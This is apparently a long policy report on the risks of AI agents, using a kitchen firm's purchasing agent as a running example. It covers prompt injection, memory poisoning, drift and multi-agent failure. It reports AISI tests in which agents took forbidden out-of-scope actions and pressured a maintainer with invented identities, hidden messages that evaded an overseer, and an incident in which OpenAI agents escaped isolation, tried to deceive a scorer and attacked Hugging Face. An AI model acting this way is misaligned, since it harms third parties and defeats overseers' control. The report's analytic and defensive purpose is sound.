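Each of the purchasing agent's permissions is reasonable alone. It needs to read suppliers' pages, send email, and see past orders so it can compare prices. Together, these permissions give an outsider a way to steal the firm's data. The outsider can hide an instruction on a web page for the agent to email them the order history, which is valuable.

Security engineers advise against giving one agent private data, untrusted input and an outward channel at the same time. Simon Willison, a British programmer who writes about AI security, popularised this rule in June 2025 and called the combination the "lethal trifecta". Meta's version, the "Agents Rule of Two", followed in October 2025. It allows an agent at most two of the three properties within a session unless a person supervises it, and it widens the third from sending information out to changing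 anything outside the agent. Meta adapted the form from a rule for Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. Chromium's programmers are told not to combine untrusted input, an unsafe programming language and high privileges in the same code.

The theft fails if any of the three parts is missing, but the rule is hard to apply because an ordinary mailbox provides all three by itself: it holds private messages, accepts text from anybody and can send mail. A browser may provide two, because requesting a web page both brings in outside text and sends text to whoever runs the site. The kitchen firm could divide the work between one agent that reads the web without access to the firm's records and another that pays approved suppliers without reading anything from outside. The second agent would have to accept only figures and part numbers from the first, since free text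 could carry an injection.

The rule also doesn't address an agent's own errors. It applies to tools, but a sequence of permitted calls to a single tool can also cause harm. The firm's approval limit applies to each payment separately, so the agent could pay the same supplier €340 three times, a total of €1,020, without the manager being told. Cartagena and Teixeira cite research in which attackers combined individually harmless tool calls into harmful sequences and succeeded more than 90% of the time. They acknowledge that their own blocking software has this limit because it checks one call at a time.

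Weaknesses can combine in the same way. In July 2025 OpenAI worked on the security of ChatGPT Agent with CAISI, then the name of the US government's AI standards centre. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team found two conventional software flaws and at first thought attackers could not use them because of other protections in the product. The team then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have given an attacker control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session. Testers who examined only the model would have missed the software flaws, and conventional security reviewers might have dismissed them.

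### Agents that went beyond their task

In July 2026 AISI announced that every model in its cybersecurity tests had sometimes taken out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden actions to finish a task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The agents were working on tasks that AISI had set, and no outside attacker was involved.

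A week later, some agents in an AISI test did this on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in one run. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

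The rate of ten in 122, about 8%, should not be applied to agents in general. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt suggested that the task had no solution within its limits. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, and most of the 19 actions were part of a single line of activity. AISI warns that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

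The incident is better evidence of what a test can overlook. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and some systems that were not, but it did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet connection. AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Anthropic identified four related incidents in another evaluator's tests, in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. As a result, an attack on a company described as simulated was an attack on a real one. Only an inspection of the network could have revealed the internet connection beforehand.

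AISI then built a simulation to study the behaviour safely. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI placed models in difficult hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on. Other AI models produced the results of every tool call, so the tested models could not reach real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack on an out-of-scope software project in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did.

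AISI also took the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour and added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs in which GPT-6 Astra acted against outside targets fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, the model asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. Nobody was there to answer, so the scaffold sent a stock reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs the model treated this as permission, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

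The stock reply is a standard part of a widely used test scaffold, and a firm that wanted its agent to work overnight might well write something similar. The kitchen firm's €500 rule would offer little protection if the scaffold replied "please continue" whenever a request for approval went unanswered. No test of the model would reveal this fault, though it would be obvious to anyone who read the scaffold's code.

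Several features of the tests could have skewed the percentages. AISI had again switched off OpenAI's filters, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, and had asked for scenarios that were likely to produce it. Souly and colleagues think the main limitation is that the model may have recognised the simulation, which could explain some of its conduct. Some runs also reached their budget limit before the model could finish an attack, which would make the percentages too low.

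### What developers' tests with tools leave out

Developers now test their models with tools, which weakens the complaint that they only examine chatbots. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against prompt injection and in realistic browsing and office environments. It found the model significantly more resistant to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol and significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. These are the right things to measure for a system like the purchasing agent. However, in AISI's simulation, the same model attacked out-of-scope targets more often than its predecessor. The settings, tools and filters differed between the tests, so both results can be true, and it would be risky to infer one from the other.

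OpenAI's comparison helps a firm choose between two models, but it does not give the failure rate of the firm's own agent. No developer could test every combination of tools, permissions and wording, since 20 tools alone allow more than a million possible sets (2²⁰). Developers can test common combinations and publish the test conditions, but somebody who knows the finished agent has to check the rest.

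Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that rules based on training computation "cannot account for AI agents" and that risk criteria should include autonomy, setting and tool use. The experiments support adding those criteria, because one line of instructions removed most of GPT-6 Astra's out-of-scope actions, and different standing instructions moved one model's results by 57 points. But they do not support dropping the model from the assessment, because when AISI ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same simulation, one completed attacks more than four times as often as the other.

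## What risks does persistent memory add?

Because the purchasing agent has persistent memory, the kitchen firm's manager doesn't have to tell it every month which suppliers deliver late. But the agent's behaviour also depends on what it has stored since the firm installed it, even though the model's weights have not changed.

### How an agent remembers

Agents store memories in several forms, and one agent may use more than one of them:

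- **Summaries.** A model condenses a past session into a short note, which the scaffold adds to later prompts.
- **Searchable stores.** The scaffold keeps old conversations, or facts taken from them, and looks up the entries that best match a new request.
- **Files.** The agent reads and writes ordinary text files. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run on a user's own computer, works this way.
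- **Saved procedures.** The agent notes how it did a job so that it can repeat the steps.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) divides the memory process into writing, storing, retrieving and using. After ordering hinges, the purchasing agent might record the supplier's account number and delivery time. When the manager next asks for hinges, the scaffold finds that entry and puts it in the prompt, and the model copies the account number into a payment.

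Writing, retrieving and reading a memory can each go wrong separately. The agent has to decide what to save before anyone knows what later sessions will need. A search can return the entry for a similar supplier instead of the right one, and the model can misread even the right entry. The manager using the agent can't see these errors unless it shows her the records it used.

### One bad record in many sessions

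Suppose the agent's memory entry for the hinge supplier contains a wrong account number, because of either an honest mistake or a prompt injection. The agent runs 2,000 sessions in a year and retrieves the entry in 5% of them, so the wrong number enters 2,000 × 0.05 = 100 sessions. If the agent acts on it in a quarter of those, 25 payments go to the wrong account. Someone who checked 20 sessions at random would have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never seeing the entry.

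The 5% is invented, but the quarter has some support from *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). The study planted one malicious text in an agent's first session and followed it through later office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna with five different open-source memory systems. With four of the five, the agent did what the attacker wanted about a quarter of the time when it retrieved the text. Across all later tasks in the same field, the attack affected 8% to 21%, depending on the memory system. That range rose to 9% to 46% when the researchers tuned the text to each system.

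With one memory system, the tuned text worked in 19% of the sessions in which the agent first read it, but in 44% of later tasks. A test that ended with the first session would have missed most of the damage.

A long, harmless history gave some protection. When the agents had already stored about 50 ordinary conversations and then worked across several fields, the planted text affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none in one system. Most agents in use for a while have a history like this, so these lower rates may be closer to normal conditions. Even so, in the system with the 5.3% rate, 45% of runs went wrong at least once.

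The risk also depends on the model. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden in Memory* that GPT-5.5 stored false memories in up to 99.8% of attempts, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of 200 that were meant to change its actions. In tests where separate software managed the memory, the false record changed the assistant's behavior in 41% to 74% of later conversations.

In *MemPoison* (2026), corrupted memory shifted 55% to 67% of responses towards the attacker's target across ten agents. The same agents scored 91% to 97% on tasks with clean memory, so ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal this weakness.

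These laboratory results measure how an agent responds to a planted record, not how often anyone plants one. However, Pulipaka and colleagues cite industry reports that such attacks are practical in realistic settings.

### Drift without an attacker

An agent's behaviour can also drift, or change gradually, as ordinary records build up in its memory. Drift is hard to measure because the agent's inputs can change at the same time. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, an energy company, in the period before its collapse. Violations such as leaked information accumulated whether or not the agent had memory, because the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive.

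The researchers therefore kept the test questions fixed and changed only the memory. They replayed the first few hundred interactions to an agent, froze its memory, asked 40 questions, and repeated this with longer and longer histories. They also put every question to the same model with no memory. They counted a violation only if the agent with memory gave an unsafe answer, the one without memory gave a safe one, and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored record.

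In two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registry, the violation rate rose to roughly 30–50% for memory systems that searched their whole history but stayed at about 10–20% for one that favoured recent material. Shuffling the interactions weakened the trend in some systems but did not remove it, so the amount stored seems to matter more than the order.

The percentages are too high to use as forecasts because the 40 questions came from a pool that had already caused at least one memory system to fail. Randomly chosen questions gave lower rates, though these also rose as the history got longer. Al-Tawaha and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real deployments.

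They found a similar pattern in OpenClaw and another platform of the same kind, using fake passwords in a sealed environment. As routine developer notes filled the memory, agents exposed the passwords more often in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on the other platform. With only 20 test tasks, the gap between those rates is about four tasks, but the increase across all seven combinations is more persuasive. No agent flagged the unsafe behaviour.

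*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents in a simulated household became easier to attack after storing experience from harmless tasks only. None returned to its original level of safety, and safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

Drift can make an agent less reliable as well as less safe. Zhu and colleagues ran ten memory systems over 50 to 200 sessions and checked what information the agents had retained. The results below are for GPT-6 Luna at session 50.

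| Memory system | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Running summary | It no longer held 56% of the facts |
| Searchable store of raw conversations | Accuracy on unchanged facts fell by 37 percentage points, although they were still in the store |
| MemoryOS, which organises memories with a model's help | It gave an outdated value for 85% of facts that had changed |

With the searchable store, the agent rarely answered "I don't know". Instead, it increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. For the kitchen firm, that would mean quoting one supplier's price for another supplier's hinges. The agent did even worse on tasks that depended on a remembered fact than on direct questions about the fact, so simple recall tests probably overstate how well an agent uses its memory.

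Routine maintenance, such as replacing an agent's model, can suddenly damage its memory. In one system that keeps rewriting its notes, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 at session 30 reduced the share of stored facts that survived to session 50 by 64 percentage points, compared with a run without the replacement. The searchable stores lost almost nothing. A firm's upgrade could therefore cause such damage even if the new model has excellent test scores.

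### Private facts in unrelated tasks

Al-Tawaha and colleagues give the example of an AI office assistant at a medical practice that has stored notes on one patient's diabetes treatment. When a second diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant retrieves the first patient's notes because they match the question. It then includes the first patient's details in its reply, even though nobody attacked the system and the search worked as intended.

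Facts that are harmless on their own can also become sensitive when combined. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, describe a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. A directory entry in a third session shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a named clinic. Later the user asks for a packing list for the appointment, and the agent may mention the counselling.

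The researchers built 288 artificial cases of this kind and told the answering model not to volunteer private facts. With six memory systems, the model fully disclosed those facts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. The rate was 22.9% when the model saw the entire history, so selective memory is safer than showing the model everything. Without any history the model disclosed nothing, but its answers scored 0.94 out of 3 for helpfulness, compared with about 1.7 to 1.8 with memory. These figures come from a small model, Qwen3.5-9B.

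Larger models also share details they shouldn't. An earlier benchmark, CIMemories, pairs invented personal profiles with tasks such as applying for a bank loan and marks which details are appropriate to share. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites violation rates of up to 69% on leading models. Training can help. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model had leaked about 26% of details at least once after 48 tasks, while a version trained to judge what suits each context stayed below 5%.

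### Reconstructing a past decision

If the purchasing agent pays the wrong account in March, an investigator in June needs to know what was in its memory at the time. By then, the agent may have corrected the entry that led to the payment, merged it into a summary or deleted it. A log of tool calls would show the payment but not the entry.

With a saved copy of the memory, the investigator can rerun the task with and without the suspect record. *DriftGuard* (2026) scores this comparison by whether the record changed the agent's next action and whether it affected security or the task's result. Zhu and colleagues use a related method to find the step that failed. They first give the model the right entry from its own store, then the original conversation. If only the original conversation produces a correct answer, the agent probably wrote the memory badly.

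### What a one-time report can cover

A report written before launch describes an agent whose memory is empty or holds only what the testers put in it, so it can't account for what the memory will contain a year later. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), slow drift may produce no detectable anomaly at any single step, so the firm may not notice when the report has gone out of date.

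The report can still be useful if it describes the memory's design, which changes less often than its contents. It can state what the agent stores, who can cause it to write a record, how long records last and whether clients share a store. It can also give results at several memory lengths instead of a single score. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) recommends simulating long use before deployment for a similar reason. A simulation won't match each customer's history, but it would at least show whether a memory system deteriorates with use.

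### Safeguards and their costs

**Versioned memory** means keeping dated copies of an agent's memory to restore or replay an earlier state. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that without a defined boundary around an agent's changing state, nobody can measure whether the system has been substantially modified. Smith, a co-author of the paper, calls for replayable memory and automatic comparison with the version that passed assessment. The copies take up storage, and details that a customer has asked the firm to erase may survive in every older version, so the copies need an expiry date and strict access limits.

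**Expiry** removes records after a set time. It would limit the harm from a bad supplier entry, and it especially suits permissions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes authorisations that remain available after the conditions behind them have changed, as when a manager waives approval during one busy week and the agent continues as if she had waived it permanently. But expiry also removes old facts that are still true. Without expiry, bad records can't be relied on to fade. In one of the *MemoryDojo* systems, a planted text still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

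**User inspection and deletion** let people correct mistakes, but they may have to read thousands of entries. Inspection can also fail when no single entry looks sensitive, as in the counselling example. Deletion can miss copies. In one *MemoryDojo* system, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved the tuned text retrieved copies the agent had made of it, sometimes alongside the original. Deleting a record also doesn't retract what the agent has already told someone.

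Retesting would catch some of the drift. The method of fixed questions and frozen memory suits this well because it leaves the working memory untouched. However, each retest takes staff time and computation, and creates another copy of private data. There is little evidence on how often to retest. The *Systematic Survey* cites simulations in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but treats the number as a rough order of magnitude. Scheduling tests by number of sessions would make more sense than scheduling them by month, with an extra test whenever the firm changes the model that writes the memory.

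Developers can also filter records before the model sees them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that caught 97% to 98% of violations in their two invented workplaces, but its scores imply around half of its warnings were false alarms. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, lists filtering, contradictory records and delay among the practical problems of running a memory system.

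Some rules are safer outside the agent's memory. In its advice on OpenClaw, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt. The kitchen firm should build the €500 limit into the payment tool, so that it still applies if a summary leaves it out.

### Memory in published standards

IMDA's framework treats persistent memory as an added risk when an agent handles sensitive data, and lists memory poisoning (planting false records) as a common security threat. For details on threats, it refers readers to Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and to OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance. It also recommends that organisations monitor agents continuously after deployment.

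Europe's standards are less settled. Smith says the draft standards for the AI Act only partly address behavioural drift, and mentions that Spain's data protection authority has published its own guidance on agents.

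## What risks arise when agents communicate with each other?

The kitchen firm's purchasing agent exchanges messages with sales agents that some suppliers run. The kitchen firm can't inspect those agents' instructions or memories. Agents inside a single firm may also exchange messages, for example if the kitchen firm used one agent to read the web and another to make payments.

When one firm runs two agents that communicate with each other, it can set their rules, keep all their messages and switch them off together. When the agents have different owners and communicate through, for example, the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), each owner sees only its own side and no one controls the whole exchange.

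### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together | The firm's two agents each assume that the other has checked an invoice |
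| Conflict | Agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none | Forty firms' agents reserve all the hinges they can find and cancel most of them later |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where they should compete | Suppliers' sales agents all keep their prices high |

"Conflict" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. Each of the forty agents serves its owner faithfully, so all of them would pass a test of whether an agent follows its owner's wishes.

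To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on different driving conventions. One learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while untrained copies failed in 2 of 40 (5%). The experiment almost guaranteed a clash, so the 77.5% rate doesn't predict how often agents would fail in real traffic. But each convention works well when everyone follows it, so testing either model alone would not have revealed the problem.

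The evidence on conflict comes from GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even agents using the best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

There is evidence of collusion from a real market. In 2017, German petrol stations began to adopt software that adjusts prices to competitors' prices, the weather and other data. Hammond and colleagues cite 2020 research that found adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with competition. This software was much simpler than today's agents. Drivers paid higher prices whether or not there was collusion, which the researchers inferred from the higher margins. That is weaker evidence than a recorded agreement.

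Reading the agents' messages would catch some collusion, but not all. In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model in innocent-looking text 26% of the time without an equally capable overseer noticing. GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating. They warn that conflict and collusion could get worse, because in both cases the agents' goals work against what people want, and more capable agents pursue their goals more effectively.

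### Errors and instructions that spread

Many failures in groups of agents have nothing to do with incentives. Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied why teams of agents fail at ordinary work such as writing software. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they annotated more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks for building such teams and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better base models would be "insufficient" to fix them all, because a badly organised team can fail even if its members are capable. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the study, covering 150 tasks in five frameworks. That version found that clearer roles and better orchestration were not enough by themselves either.

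*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures among agents that estimated probabilities together. In one case, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. In another, the agents criticised each other's answers until the group abandoned a correct minority view. Adding a reviewer therefore doesn't always make a team more reliable.

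These studies are better at identifying failures than at estimating how often they happen in practice. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer and recommends that others test its classification on agents in open-ended use.

An injected instruction can spread between agents the same way an error can. For example, a supplier's sales agent might read a planted line saying that the supplier's bank account has changed, and repeat it to customers' purchasing agents. The kitchen firm's agent would then receive the false account number from a supplier it knows, so a rule against trusting unfamiliar web pages would not help.

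Whether an instruction keeps spreading between agents depends on how many others each affected agent contacts and how often they follow it. In a hypothetical network where each affected agent contacts five others and 30% of those follow the instruction, it affects 1.5 new agents on average. The number of newly affected agents then grows by half at each step, and the tenth step adds about 58 (1.5¹⁰), though in a real network the agents would eventually run out of new contacts. If only 10% follow the instruction, the average is 0.5 and it soon dies out. A test of a single agent could measure how often it follows the instruction, but the number of contacts depends on which other agents people have connected it to.

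### Testing agents one at a time

A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten agents have 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three, while 1,200 agents have 719,400 pairs and about 287 million groups of three.

The work is somewhat less than these numbers imply, because many agents are copies of the same model. If 1,200 agents run on two models, there are three kinds of pair to test: two copies of one model, two copies of the other, and one of each. But copies of a model can behave differently once they have different tasks, tools and memories. Pairwise tests also miss what happens when hundreds of agents read the same message.

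Testers could instead focus on how the agents are arranged. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* suggests that it may be possible to predict the most likely types of failure from a team's configuration alone, although this rests on a small experiment. If the finding holds up, a firm could use a diagram of which agent checks which to anticipate likely failures before running any of the agents.

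When agents have different owners, someone has to bring them together for testing. Hammond and colleagues note that developers may be reluctant to do this because of commercial secrets, and suggest that government AI institutes could help.

### Responsibility along a chain of delegation

Suppose the manager asks the purchasing agent for hinges, the purchasing agent passes the specification to a supplier's sales agent, and the sales agent books delivery through a courier's agent. The hinges arrive at the wrong address. Because every agent acted on the message it received, each owner can blame the previous one in the chain.

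Hammond and colleagues see two legal difficulties. First, it may be unclear who is liable for even one agent's mistake, since liability often depends on what a person should reasonably have expected, and courts have rarely considered what to expect of AI agents. Second, even if that were settled, a court would still have to divide the blame between several owners. The existing doctrine of joint and several liability could help with this, because it lets an injured party claim the whole loss from any one of those responsible and leaves them to divide the cost among themselves.

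A court would also need to know where the error began. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reviews methods for tracing a failure to the responsible agent and step. One of them, AgenTracer, was trained on records in which researchers had deliberately introduced faults or replayed a task with one step changed. Most of these methods need a record of what every agent did. The kitchen firm could keep such a record for its own two agents, but for the hinge order it would need the cooperation of the supplier and the courier.

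### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They reconstructed events from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

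The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The test's creators estimate that roughly 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so OpenAI unintentionally gave many agents an impossible task. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some for days. Each had its own sandbox, but they all got software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of one another's activity.

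On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used the store to leave a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

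The agents organised much of this work themselves. One became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to it. The agents adopted labels such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other, and set up mailboxes. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign messages cryptographically. The system didn't always work well. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

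Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't observe how the answer is scored. Several agents therefore left behind scripts that would send details of the scoring process to the message board after they had stopped. These scripts didn't help the agents that left them, and a faulty one could make its agent fail. "Recruiters" looked for agents that were running out of budget and pressed them to run these experiments.

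The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search for information about the scorer. Early on 11 July, one agent posted a working method for extracting data from the company's servers. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% that day, and by the afternoon about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned it. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

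### Why the agents took part

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report likewise says they inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had read far more of the agents' reasoning than was available to the early press, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have been of little use. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, and the damage to Hugging Face was a side effect.

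Many agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was out of scope and unethical. Wijk and colleagues found that they joined because they expected the research to help the whole group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". About 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. Such training may have led agents to treat requests on the board as instructions, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

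These findings about motive are less certain than the message counts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These agents made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and could have misled the investigators without being caught. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

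### What a report on the model could have predicted

The internal model would probably not have had a public report. California's act, the only one of the three state acts in force in July 2026, requires a transparency report when a developer releases a model, and OpenAI never intended to release this one. Any summary of internal risks that OpenAI sent to the state would have been confidential.

If OpenAI had written a full report anyway, it could have warned about the model's hacking ability, its training for persistence and collaboration, and its behaviour when a task is impossible. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also sometimes overstepped its limits in AISI's cybersecurity tests. Anyone who read all this would have had reason to expect some agents to try to cheat.

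The scale of the incident depended on other facts that a report on the model would not normally include: OpenAI was about to run tens of thousands of copies at once, the copies would share a software store, and a third or more of the tasks might be impossible. Hammond and colleagues recommend adding documents that record such connections, including "ecosystem graphs" of how datasets, models and products depend on each other. A similar map of OpenAI's test environment would have shown that every supposedly isolated agent was connected to the same store.

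A record of the agents' earlier behaviour would have been more useful for predicting what happened in July than any test of one agent in a sandbox. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file that it could not reach, and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes there and began to reply. On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's staff to a group of agents that were using the store as a message board during an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognise at the time how significant the messages were.

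### Was it an ordinary security failure?

Much of the evidence suggests this was a failure of isolation and access control. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials for a store that was not designed to keep its users apart. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. Security lapses outside OpenAI also helped the agents, which found Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet and worked partly through computers that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had rented. According to Modal's technology chief, quoted in Willison (2026), this customer had let anyone on the internet run code there. OpenAI had also switched off its usual safeguards against cyberattacks for the test, and says that the system-level guardrails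 in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe.

A security engineer could reasonably conclude that proper isolation would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face. The number of agents involved does not refute this, because hundreds of copies of one model might all respond to the same obstacle in the same way without influencing each other.

Some of the evidence suggests that the break-ins were connected. Participation jumped after one agent shared a working method, and many agents dropped other projects to join. The experiments on the scorer also needed a group, because an agent that has stopped running can't use its script's output. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a very long run. They did not test this by giving one agent the same total budget, and they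 could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period investigated.

Closing one channel did not end the communication either. In early July, after the agents' activity crashed the store, OpenAI erased the old messages, removed the shared credentials from new runs and blocked several routes through the store. By 8 July agents were communicating again, this time by putting messages in folder names. OpenAI notes that it had trained the internal model while the earlier message board was available. Better access control might also have blocked the use of folder names, but only if someone had anticipated it.

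Isolation also doesn't suit every agent. It works for a hacking test, where agents don't need to talk to each other, but a purchasing agent is useless if it can't contact suppliers. The kitchen firm can limit what a sales agent's message can trigger, for instance by requiring the manager to confirm any change of bank account, but it can't stop the suppliers' agents from messaging each other and would have no record of those messages.

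## What do developers publish about their agents, and what should they publish?

Most agent developers publish far more about what their products can do than about how safe they are. The fullest evidence comes from the 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026 and revised in May. They filled in 45 fields for each of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, using public documents, websites and demos, and made corrections where developers replied. The Index measures disclosure rather than safety, because the team did not test any of the agents.

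### Safety information in the Index

Eight of the 45 fields cover safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. The team found no public information for 135 of these (56%), compared with 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%) across all 45 fields.

| Type of agent | Agents | Empty safety fields | Share empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms, on which businesses build agents | 13 | 69 of 104 | 66% |
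| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 | 44% |

The two types of agent with the most gaps also tend to run with the least supervision. Browser agents usually run at autonomy level 4 or 5. Agents built on enterprise platforms often run at levels 3 to 5, and an event such as a new email can start them without anyone's involvement.

Developers disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. There was no information on testing by outsiders for 23, and Claude, ChatGPT and Codex are the only agents the paper names as having documented outside tests. Nine agents had scores on capability benchmarks. Developers referred to a company safety framework for half of the 30, but a framework describes how a company intends to manage risk and contains no evidence about a particular product. Claude Code was the only agent with information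 in all eight safety fields. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one.

A field can be empty even if someone did the work. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they could not find anything and "None" where they had confirmed there was nothing. They also recorded only what developers had published about the agent, not about the model inside it, so an agent built on a thoroughly tested model could still have eight empty fields. This is the right way to count if scaffolds, tools and memory change behaviour as much as the experiments suggest, but it makes the totals look worse than they would if the model's own card were counted.

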